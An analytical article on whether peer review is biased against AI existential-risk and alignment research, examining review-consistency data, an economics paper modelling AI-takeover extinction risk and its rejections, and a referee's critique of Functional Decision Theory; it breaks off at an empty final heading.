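# Are academic journals biased against research on AI risk and alignment?

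## How journals select papers, and what would count as bias

Academic journals choose what to publish through peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript and an editor then accepts or rejects it. Some researchers say that this process works against their papers on AI existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) or AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend). In its simplest form, their claim is that journals reject these papers because of their subject and would have accepted work of the same quality on another subject.

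The strongest complaint comes from an economist whose paper on extinction risk was rejected seven times without review, and who suspects that the idea itself scares editors away. The founders of a new journal for alignment research make a milder complaint. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they say existing venues leave a gap for "careful, often difficult-to-evaluate foundational work", which has more to do with what reviewers know how to judge than with what they dislike. The two complaints call for different evidence, because a paper can fail at several stages of the selection process, and for different reasons at each.

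### From submission to decision

Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*. An editor first checks whether the manuscript suits the journal and meets its formal standards, such as those on format and ethics. The editor then invites referees, who are researchers in the same field, to read the manuscript independently and recommend for or against publication. If the editor still considers the paper a candidate for publication, the authors revise it, the referees may read it again, and the editor decides.

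Editors reject many manuscripts without sending them to a referee. These desk rejections account for 40 to 70% of all decisions at many business and management journals, according to Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*. The editor usually reads the title, abstract and cover letter, and perhaps skims the introduction and methods, to judge whether the paper fits the journal's readership and whether it is clear, new and sound enough to be worth a referee's time. A short rejection letter may not show whether the paper was rejected for fit or for quality.

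Jiang points to surveys in which researchers decline more than half of all invitations to review, and to editors who struggle to find even two willing referees. An editor who expects trouble finding referees for a paper therefore has a reason to reject it at the desk, without review, that has little to do with its merit. In Jiang's simulation of business journals, a desk decision takes about nine days but each round of review takes four to six months, and an author whose paper is rejected after review at two journals can easily lose a year.

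### Conferences and preprints

In computer science, the main reviewed venue is the conference rather than the journal. All papers are due by one deadline, and reviewers judge them as a batch. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the 2021 cycle ran from 28 May to 28 September. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran that cycle, describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. At least three reviewers read almost every submission, authors had a week to respond, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a set of papers) recommended a decision to more senior chairs. Papers did not go through the long revision that journals allow. FAccT (2026), a computing conference on fairness and accountability, added a revise-and-resubmit step only this year. Machine learning also has journals, which review papers on a rolling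 schedule, and NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 of their papers to its December meeting.

Researchers in this field seldom wait for a journal's decision before reading a paper. Authors post a preprint, a version made public before or without peer review, usually on the arXiv server, and others may build on it months before any reviewer reports. Rejection by a journal therefore affects an author's credentials more than the paper's readership.

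The conferences are also overloaded. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, wrote in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* that in some cycles there are too many good-faith papers for the system to handle. The letter was about papers on every subject.

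### Topic bias and five other explanations

Topic bias means that a paper's subject lowers its chance of acceptance, compared with papers of equal quality and equal fit with the venue. It is hard to show because the comparison has to account for quality and fit. Many rejections are not enough to show it, since at least five other things can cause them.

The most mundane reason for rejecting a paper is poor fit with the journal's scope. A labour economics journal may turn away an excellent paper on monetary policy without being biased. A journal's back issues help show whether it applies its scope consistently. If it has published speculative papers on asteroid strikes or runaway climate change and rejects only the ones about AI, "out of scope" looks like a pretext. Scope was probably the real reason if a journal that lists AI risk among its subjects readily sends the same manuscript to referees.

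Or the editor may not know anyone qualified to judge the work. The NeurIPS chairs wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that, for new subjects in general, even experienced reviewers may struggle while the expert community is still forming. NeurIPS asks reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5. If reviewers are unqualified, they should report low confidence and give widely varying scores, and papers should do better once a venue finds specialists. Prejudice would more likely produce low scores from confident reviewers, including specialists. This test is imperfect because unqualified reviewers can also be confident.

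Much writing on AI risk consists of arguments or models about events that have not happened, and many venues prefer data. To separate this preference from bias against the topic, one could compare theoretical papers on AI risk with theoretical papers on other subjects at the same venue, and with experimental papers on AI risk. If the venue accepts few theoretical papers on any subject but readily accepts experimental papers on AI risk, the topic is not the obstacle. There is some evidence that papers based on argument are accepted less often whatever their subject. When NeurIPS (2025) opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view, it accepted 40 of the 496 it considered, about 8%, compared with 24.5% in its main track. This gap is a rough hint at best, because the two tracks had separate committees and criteria, and the position track was in its first year.

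Journals may be rejecting papers on AI risk and alignment because the papers are weak. This is the hardest explanation to check, because the evidence of weakness comes from the referees whose fairness is in dispute. Experts with no stake in the outcome, including some who doubt that AI is dangerous, could help by rating the manuscripts without knowing whether journals had accepted them. If readers friendly to the subject find the same faults as the hostile referees did, the faults are probably real.

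Finally, a low count of published papers on AI risk could mean that journals reject them or that few are submitted. Telling these apart requires the acceptance rate (accepted papers divided by submitted papers) for AI risk and for comparable work on other subjects, and journals rarely publish it by subject. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, is more open. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public records of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, including 17,426 that the conference rejected and 7,474 that their authors withdrew, so the calculation is at least possible there. Without acceptance rates, even the growth in accepted papers on AI safety (the wider field that studies how to prevent harm from capable AI systems) could reflect only growth in submissions.

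### Experiments on referees

Researchers have tested referees for other kinds of bias by changing one thing in a manuscript and keeping the rest the same. In the classic case, *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Mahoney sent a short report of an invented experiment to 75 referees from the list of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. The report was about whether rewarding preschool children for solving puzzles reduces their interest in puzzles, which behaviourists denied. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. One group saw data that supported the behaviourist view. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same data contradicted it. Other groups saw ambiguous data or no results.

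Mahoney got 67 reviews back. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average recommendation was 3.2 for the welcome result, 1.8 for the unwelcome one, and 3.4 when referees saw no results. Referees rated the identical methods 4.2 on average with the welcome result and 2.4 with the unwelcome one. Because of a typing error, the manuscript gave a number of children that could not be divided into the groups it described. Only 25% of the referees with the welcome result noticed, against 71% of those with the unwelcome one.

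That slip matters for the "weak papers" explanation. A referee's report may list real errors and still be biased, if the referee would have overlooked the same errors in a paper whose conclusion they preferred. However, Mahoney's referees objected to the paper's conclusion rather than its topic, which all five groups rated as about equally relevant, between 4.9 and 5.3. The nearest parallel would be a referee who is glad to read about AI and economic growth but objects when the model ends in extinction.

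Mahoney's groups were small, about fifteen people each, and the journal had an unusually strong house view. Later studies had mixed results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. They recommended a version with a positive finding more often than an otherwise identical version that found no difference, and they again spotted more errors in the no-difference version. Discover magazine, reporting on a later field experiment with dummy submissions, noted that earlier studies of this design had generally found larger effects. In the most recent test, with data mostly from 2020, Augusteijn and colleagues had 800 psychology academics and students rate an abstract. Larger samples raised the ratings, but statistical significance made no difference. This test does not really replicate Mahoney's, because the raters judged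 a paragraph rather than a manuscript, and nobody varied whether the finding agreed with the rater's own theory.

Work on AI risk might also suffer if reviewers generally dislike unfamiliar ideas. The usual evidence that they do is anecdotal. *Emerging trends in peer review*, for example, mentions the many papers that reviewers first rejected and that later won their authors Nobel prizes. Such cases do not show how often reviewers reject ordinary papers, or how many unfamiliar papers deserved rejection.

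Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers and reported the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each reviewer scored a paper's overall quality and marked whether it was different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact, or merely incremental. The correlation between the two committees was 0.55 for quality but only 0.27 for impact. Some of that gap may come from the scales, since quality had ten points and impact two. Still, reviewers seem to agree less about which work is original than about which work is good. This suggests unreliability rather than hostility, because it makes decisions on unusual papers more random, which will sometimes work in their favour.

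### How much of a rejection is chance

The same experiment gives the best measure of luck in peer review, and the NeurIPS chairs repeated it on a larger scale in 2021. Each time, the chairs duplicated about a tenth of the submissions and gave the two copies to independent committees. In 2021, the committees did not know that a second copy existed. Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the results of the two experiments.

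| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Chance that the other committee would reject an accepted paper | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Chance that the other committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They would have agreed less if NeurIPS had accepted only the papers marked for a talk or a spotlight. One committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common.

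With this much noise, a good paper can be rejected several times by chance. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to the two experiments to estimate the odds of acceptance for papers of different quality. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% should get in, but they estimate that it does only 51% of the time. If it is submitted to three equally selective venues that decide independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49, or about 12%. At a conference the size of NeurIPS 2026, about 4,600 papers would fall in that range. About 540 of them would be rejected three times in a row, and their authors might reasonably start to suspect bias.

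In practice, a paper's chances of publication are somewhat better, because authors revise rejected papers and submit them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues.

In Jiang's simulation, top business journals desk-reject 70% of submissions and middling ones 50%. If each decision were independent, about 8% of papers sent to seven top journals would be desk-rejected by all seven, compared with fewer than 1% of papers sent to seven middling ones. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because each editor sees a paper with the same subject and the same faults. A long enough run of desk rejections therefore suggests that something about the paper puts editors off, but it doesn't show whether the problem is the topic, the fit or the quality.

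Journals seem no more consistent than conferences. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an old experiment in which researchers resubmitted articles to the journals that had recently published them. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went on to review, and reviewers rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. Huang describes the 2014 and 2021 trials as the only direct measurements. Using public scores, Huang estimates that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 trial, it somewhat overstated how consistent reviewers were.

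None of this rules out topic bias, because experiments of this kind cannot detect it. If both committees disliked papers about extinction, both would reject them, and the result would count as agreement. Similarly, in the model of Arbuzov and colleagues, a taste that every reader shares counts as quality, whether or not it is right. Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency for this reason. They argue that when reviewers are bound to make mistakes, varied mistakes are better than uniform ones, which would exclude the same type of paper every time.

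To detect a shared prejudice, someone would have to vary a paper's subject the way Mahoney varied results. They could, for example, send out two versions of the same economic model, one in which AI causes the catastrophe and one in which a pandemic does. Such experiments are rare for any kind of bias. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that venues typically forbid simultaneous submissions, and that publication matters too much to the people involved for experimenters to interfere with it freely.

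## An economics paper on extinction risk that was rejected seven times without review

Without experiments that vary a paper's subject, the case for topic bias rests mostly on the histories of individual papers. Jakub Growiec, the economist who suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away, is a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics. He used to study long-run economic growth, and in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026) he sums up his old attitude to it as "the more, the better". He and Klaus Prettner of Vienna University of Economics and Business then addressed whether faster growth from AI would be worth a risk of human extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's subjective probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe.

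### How much risk growth is worth

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Growiec and Prettner use a stricter definition: machines that perform every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, such AI arrives with probability p1. With probability p2 it then takes over the important decisions, because firms and armies that keep slower humans in charge lose out to those that don't. With probability p3 its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, which leads to extinction. If its goals start out right, there is still a probability p4 that it cannot correct them when circumstances change, and the catastrophe comes later. Adding the two routes gives

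p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If takeover is certain and p3 and p4 are both 10%, p(doom) is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

Takeover is also the only way to get very fast growth in this model, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. Without takeover, consumption grows at its historical rate of 1.75% a year. With takeover, Growiec and Prettner try rates from 5% to 40% and use 30% for their main example. They imagine a benevolent planner who must choose between slow, safe growth and fast, risky growth.

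The planner values consumption C according to the formula u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), assigns extinction a utility of zero, and discounts the future by 3% a year in the main example. The higher the risk aversion θ, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, utility never exceeds 1/(θ − 1), however high consumption rises. At θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, that limit is 2. There is no limit when θ is 1 or below.

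Suppose that misaligned AI kills everyone at once with probability p3 on the fast path. Total welfare is W0 on the slow path and WA on the fast path if all goes well. Expected welfare on the fast path is then (1 − p3) × WA, so the planner should choose that path only if p3 is below 1 − W0/WA. If utility has a ceiling, WA is barely larger than W0, so the acceptable risk is tiny. Growiec and Prettner also calculate how soon certain extinction would have to come for the planner to prefer to do without the technology.

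| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One passage of the paper misstates the 0.28% as 0.0028%.) If the danger instead keeps rising with consumption, a planner with θ = 1.5 never accepts the technology.

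The paper's main policy conclusion comes from a different calculation of how much society should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. Here Growiec and Prettner use θ = 1, which makes the planner more willing to gamble. Even so, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They also try a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after fifty years, which they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the least worried experts. The planner would still give up 25% of consumption every year. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

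These percentages are the price of removing the risk completely. The model does not estimate how much a given amount of alignment research would reduce the risk. It therefore supports the claim that safety would be worth a great deal, but it does not show whether research can achieve it.

The 0.28% threshold also depends heavily on the ratio of today's consumption to bare subsistence, which the paper hardly discusses. The formula reproduces the thresholds in the table if that ratio is about 47,000. That number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If consumption were 100 times subsistence, the formula would give a threshold of about 6%. The argument for spending on safety is less sensitive to this ratio. At 100 times subsistence, the planner with θ = 1 would still pay about 77% of consumption to remove a 10% risk.

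### Seven desk rejections and one review

Growiec described what happened to the paper in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, a November 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum whose users often discuss AI risk. He wrote that he and Prettner had presented the paper at several conferences and seminars and met no real pushback. Seven journals then rejected it without review.

Growiec names only one of the seven journals, *Futures*, which is "for the interdisciplinary study of futures, visioning, anticipation and foresight". *Futures* rejected the paper because "the topic of your manuscript falls outside of the scope of this journal". But in 2019 it published Alexey Turchin's *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI*. The editor's real objection may have been to the method, since a welfare model with two dozen numbered equations is an odd fit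 for an interdisciplinary readership. Growiec doesn't report what the other six journals wrote.

An eighth journal sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it. Growiec says one of the reviews was four short sentences long. Neither review is public, so readers can judge them only by the lines he chose to quote.

### The referees' objections

One referee called the paper's probabilities "highly subjective", and the other complained that they lacked "substantive basic factual support". Growiec replies that they are subjective by design. He points out that p(doom) can't be measured from past cases, because humanity has never lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He adds that the central argument doesn't depend on any specific probability.

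He is right about the thresholds. The 0.28% comes from the model and doesn't depend on any expert's guess. But to draw a conclusion about policy, someone still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below the threshold. With θ = 1.5 that is fairly easy, because most of the expert estimates Growiec and Prettner cite are far above 0.28%. With θ = 1 the threshold is 45%, and well-informed people will disagree about whether the real risk exceeds it. The referees would have had a better case against the choice of θ than against the probabilities.

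Referee 1 also found the definitions of alignment and "correctability" (the paper's word is corrigibility) too abstract, and said the paper lacked "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways". Growiec answers that nobody has solved alignment yet, so there are no such pathways to describe. That answer seems fair for an economics paper. Economists can work out what removing a danger would be worth before anyone knows how to do it, and both concepts appear in the calculations only as the probabilities p3 and p4.

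The referee was partly right about the definitions, though. By alignment, Growiec and Prettner mean that an AI's goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humanity, which is much harder to achieve than an AI doing what its designers or users intend. Corrigibility normally means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, but in their model it means that the AI corrects its own goals, because after a takeover nobody else can. A specialist in alignment might well have objected to this. But a referee who gets the word wrong is probably not a specialist, which suggests that the editor had trouble finding a qualified referee.

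The last objection was that it is "overly absolute" to assume that a takeover can never be reversed. Growiec jokes in reply that he must have missed the fact that John Connor or Ethan Hunt, the heroes of the *Terminator* and *Mission: Impossible* films, may actually win. The assumption deserved a better defence. In the paper, he and Prettner justify it in one sentence, saying that AI capabilities grow much faster than human ones.

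The assumption matters little for the main result. If everyone dies at once, nobody is left to reverse anything. If people had time to fight back and won nine times out of ten, a 10% risk of extinction would fall to about 1%, which is still more than 0.28%.

It matters much more when the danger builds up slowly. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner modelled a world in which people stay in charge and found that the risk rises with growth and then falls. Growiec and Prettner say this happens because people notice the danger and put more effort into safety. They expect the same from an AI that can correct its goals. An AI whose goals are locked in may never make that effort, and extinction is then certain eventually. So their finding that the planner should never accept a steadily growing danger depends on the assumption that nobody can step in.

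A referee could reasonably ask about all of these, but none is an error in the argument. Neither referee mentions the scale of consumption in the passages Growiec quotes, though that would have been a more damaging criticism.

### How unlucky the authors were

If each journal desk-rejects a share d of its submissions and decides independently, the chance of seven desk rejections in a row is d^7. That is 0.8% if d is 0.5, 21% if it is 0.8, and 48% if it is 0.9. Growiec names only one of the seven journals, so nobody else can calculate the chance from their actual rates. At the rates Jiang gives for business journals, it would be at most 8%. Authors also tend to start with selective journals and then try less selective ones. If four journals desk-rejected 70% of papers and the next three desk-rejected 50%, the chance would be 3%.

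The assumption of independence makes these numbers too low. If half of all papers look promising and have a 20% chance of desk rejection at any journal, while the other half have an 80% chance, the average is still 50%. But the chance that seven journals in a row desk-reject a randomly chosen paper is about 10%, thirteen times higher than if every paper had a 50% chance. Almost every paper rejected seven times in a row would come from the unpromising half, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain Growiec and Prettner's seven rejections.

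Authors are also more likely to write about their rejections when they have had an unusual number of them. If 1,000 authors each sent a paper to seven journals that desk-reject half of their submissions, about eight would get seven desk rejections by chance alone. The other 992 would mostly have little reason to write about theirs. Readers and moderators then affect which accounts get more attention. Growiec's post reached LessWrong's "Curated & Popular" podcast, which only narrates posts that moderators pick or that get a lot of votes.

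In *If At First You Don't Succeed…*, Rieck gave the rejection history of all his own machine learning papers. Most were accepted on the first try, but a few took many more. Conferences rejected one paper, on generating molecules, four times before ICLR accepted it in 2025. Because these were conference rejections in another field, we can't use them to estimate a rejection rate for economics journals. They do show that a paper unrelated to extinction risk can be rejected many times.

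### A preference for data, or fear of the subject

Growiec offers two explanations of his own. One is that journals prefer empirical studies. He thinks this preference makes sense in most fields but not for AI, which changes so fast that economists may only begin to understand the effects of GPT-3 once people are using GPT-5. Both referees at the one journal that reviewed the paper asked for facts, which gives this explanation some direct support, at least for that journal.

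It can't be the whole story, because economics journals do publish models of the future of AI. Growiec alludes to a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. Journals might therefore accept theory as long as the predicted effects are small. That would resemble Mahoney's finding that referees apply stricter standards to a conclusion they dislike. But the comparison with Growiec and Prettner is imperfect, because Acemoglu has a Nobel prize and his calculation uses existing estimates of which tasks AI can do.

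In a comment on another post, Growiec gives a somewhat different reason: "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, journal editors prefer to play it safe". He writes that authors who make small changes to established models have a much easier time. This fits his own paper well, because economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital and labour, while Growiec and Prettner divide them into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. An editor could object to this setup without considering the part about extinction.

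His other main explanation is that AI existential risk frightens editors. He argues that people are known to avoid thinking about their own deaths, and that human extinction is probably even scarier. Editors may also see nothing to gain from publishing a prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to credit the journal if it came true.

This is a guess about what editors think, and Growiec has no letter or remark from an editor to support it. His wider complaint counts against it a little, because he says theoretical papers about the promises of transformative AI are also extremely hard to publish, though he thinks papers about the risks are even harder. If journals reject the hopeful papers too, much of the difficulty must come from something other than fear.

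A commenter on Growiec's post reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections, and added that publishing on resilience to nuclear winter was "even worse". The ten acceptances are some evidence against the idea that editors can't face the subject of transformative AI. The remark about nuclear winter could mean that editors avoid research on catastrophes in general, whether or not AI causes them, or that both fields are small and short of referees. Growiec himself calls the economics of transformative AI "a niche topic".

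Outside the journals, at least some economists are comfortable with the subject. In May 2026 a branch of the Economic Society of Australia helped organise a public lecture by a government minister, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

### Papers that journals accepted

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the paper hardest to reconcile with the fear explanation, because it appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which Growiec counts as a top-tier journal. Like Growiec and Prettner, Jones weighs faster growth against the risk that AI ends humanity, using the same type of utility function. He treats the danger as a single gamble, whereas they add extinction that comes later. He also considers an AI that cures diseases and lowers mortality, which makes the gamble more attractive. His conclusion about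 θ is much like theirs. When θ is above 1, he writes, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable".

So a leading journal published a theoretical model in which AI may kill everyone. Growiec attributes this to Jones's "stellar reputation". If he is right, editors may be biased towards famous authors, or may dislike the topic but make exceptions for them. An editor could also have rejected a second model of the same trade-off solely because it was less new once Jones's article was in print.

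Growiec also mentions a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates much of the new research in economics. The NBER invited the contributions, so the volume is a sign of interest among prominent economists but little evidence of how an unsolicited manuscript would fare. Growiec considers edited volumes a weaker check on quality than peer review, because authors often choose their own reviewers.

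His post doesn't mention that he had already published a journal article on the subject. *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) discusses AI as a possible end to human civilisation, and its title made the subject clear to editors. *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, a journal of a technical university in Vilnius, received the manuscript in July 2023 and accepted it in March 2024.

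*The Economics of p(doom)* has now also been published. According to Growiec's publication list, it came out in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, with both "p(doom)" and "existential risk" still in the title. Growiec and Prettner (2026) posted the replication files on 29 May, less than seven months after the complaint on LessWrong. The paper had changed a little in the meantime. The March 2025 version gave a self-replicating lethal nanobot as an example of something a misaligned AI might produce, while the revised version gives bacteria that help to generate energy but kill people. The more sober tone may have helped, although the argument stayed the same.

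That makes at least nine submissions for one acceptance, which is not extraordinary, since an author with a 10% chance at each journal would need ten on average. The paper was eventually accepted, so its subject alone didn't make it unpublishable, but the subject may still have delayed Growiec and Prettner by a year or kept them out of a more prestigious journal.

No other economist seems to have published a similar count of rejections in 2026. Some related papers remain unpublished, but it is hard to know why. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, and was still a preprint in late 2026. Aschenbrenner's draft dates from 2019, and the revised *p(doom)* paper still lists a later version, written with Philip Trammell, as a technical report. Journals may have rejected that version, or Aschenbrenner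 and Trammell may never have submitted it.

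## A decision theory paper whose referee published the report

A case from philosophy is better documented than Growiec's because the referee put most of his report online, while Growiec quoted only some lines from his referees. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a new theory of rational choice, and a philosophy journal rejected a version of the paper. The referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, explained what he had told the editors and why in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post on his blog.

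Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. It belongs to agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what rational agents are and how they decide, meant to help with alignment. But the paper hardly mentions AI, and philosophers have argued about its main example since the 1960s, so an editor could not easily have called it out of scope or been alarmed by it. Any bias against the paper was more likely to come from its unfamiliar approach or from its authors working outside universities.

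### One box or two

The main example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in B only if she expected the agent to take B alone, and she has already left.

Under causal decision theory, the agent compares what each act would cause. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Nothing the agent does now can change p, so she takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

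Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so the prediction should change with the answer, much as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the functional agent takes one box.

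So does a follower of evidential decision theory, who picks whichever act would be the best news. But that theory has trouble with other cases. Suppose an honest predictor sends a householder a letter only if either her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. The evidential agent pays, because people who get the letter and pay have no termites. The functional agent doesn't pay, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

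Other cases are harder to accept. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, the functional agent still leaves the $1,000 behind. She also refuses to pay a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost her $1,000,000, provided he is good at predicting who will pay. If e is the probability that he mistakenly blackmails someone who would refuse, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while paying costs $1,000. So she refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

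All this requires the agent to imagine that a fixed mathematical function gives a different output than it does, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

### What the referee objected to

Schwarz recommended that the journal, which he doesn't name, let the authors resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz found that understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. The paper got further than Growiec and Prettner's did at seven journals.

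He thinks the theory is wrong, and calls some of its recommendations "insane". If paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, he writes, of course you should pay. But he says this was not why he held the paper back, since he is rarely convinced by papers that do get published. He thinks a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, correctly describe how it relates to the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first of these standards.

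Schwarz complained that the paper was unclear because the authors kept switching between asking what would happen if the agent chose an act and asking what would happen if the theory recommended it. For example, if box B is transparent and visibly empty, then in ordinary English you would get nothing if you took only that box, but parts of the paper seemed to imply that you would get a million. He advised the authors to drop such claims and use only the second question.

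His most serious objection was to the impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false premise. If the theory in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that B is empty, that B contains a million, and that B contains a round square. He also doubted the authors' claim that they could use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler principles. The theorem requires coherent probabilities, and an impossible supposition probably makes them incoherent.

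Schwarz also pointed out that the claim that functional agents "outperform" others depends on how one measures performance. Someone who already holds the blackmail letter does better by paying, although people known to refuse may receive fewer letters over a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. A causal decision theorist would answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in that sense, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

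Schwarz also found the paper's criticism of rival theories "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken", and said the paper did not mention two similar proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The public version lists an article by Gauthier among its forerunners, but not the book Schwarz had in mind.

The first of these complaints is mainly about style, and the rest concern the arguments and the literature. None is about the subject. Schwarz denies outright that the paper was rejected because its authors were outsiders. But that is his own account of his motives, and he was hardly neutral, since he writes that he knows of no case in which causal decision theory, properly stated, goes wrong. Mahoney's experiment suggests that a referee who disagrees with a paper will find more faults in it than a sympathetic one would.

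Still, the faults seem real, and the authors concede the biggest gap themselves. The public version also has arithmetic errors. It puts the evidential agent's expected winnings from taking one box at $999,000, when the same odds give $990,000. It also has the functional agent pay the blackmailer if his chance of error is 0.011%, although by the paper's own reasoning she should refuse whenever that chance is under 0.1%.

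### The defenders' replies

LessWrong readers discussed the post in the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Most defended the theory and did not address the report's numbered complaints. A common reply was that the blackmail example is impossible, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered under his own post that he had meant a very reliable predictor, not a perfect one. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss that case too, and their agent still refuses if the predictor is reliable enough.

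In 2022 another defender correctly objected that the functional agent would pay if the demand were small enough. With a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000, she refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz replied, also correctly, that at some level of reliability she still accepts ruin to save a dollar. The two disagree about whether that is absurd, and Schwarz had already conceded that neither side could prove its answer from neutral premises.

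In Schwarz's second example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. According to Schwarz, the theory therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal agent. In another instance of the dispute about "fair" problems, a commenter called the comparison unfair because the causal agent can choose a happy childless life, while the functional agent's alternative is never having been born.

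The most admired reply came from a user, dxu, who argued that philosophers wrongly treat the way you got into a situation as irrelevant to what you should do. On this view, the person reading the blackmail letter may be only a hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is predicting, and by refusing she makes it likely that the real person never gets a letter. Another commenter objected that the paper never states or defends such a view, so philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing it. Even dxu, who supports the theory, conceded that the authors' explanation "didn't manage to convey it", so the referee's complaint about clarity is hard to attribute to hostility.

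Schwarz later wrote that another reason the theory has not caught on among philosophers is "the hubris with which it is usually defended". That reason is unrelated to the merits of a manuscript, and it suggests that relations between philosophers and the theory's defenders were poor. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a post by another critic, many people in the LessWrong community take the theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists don't, and few of them have discussed it publicly.

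### A related paper in a leading journal

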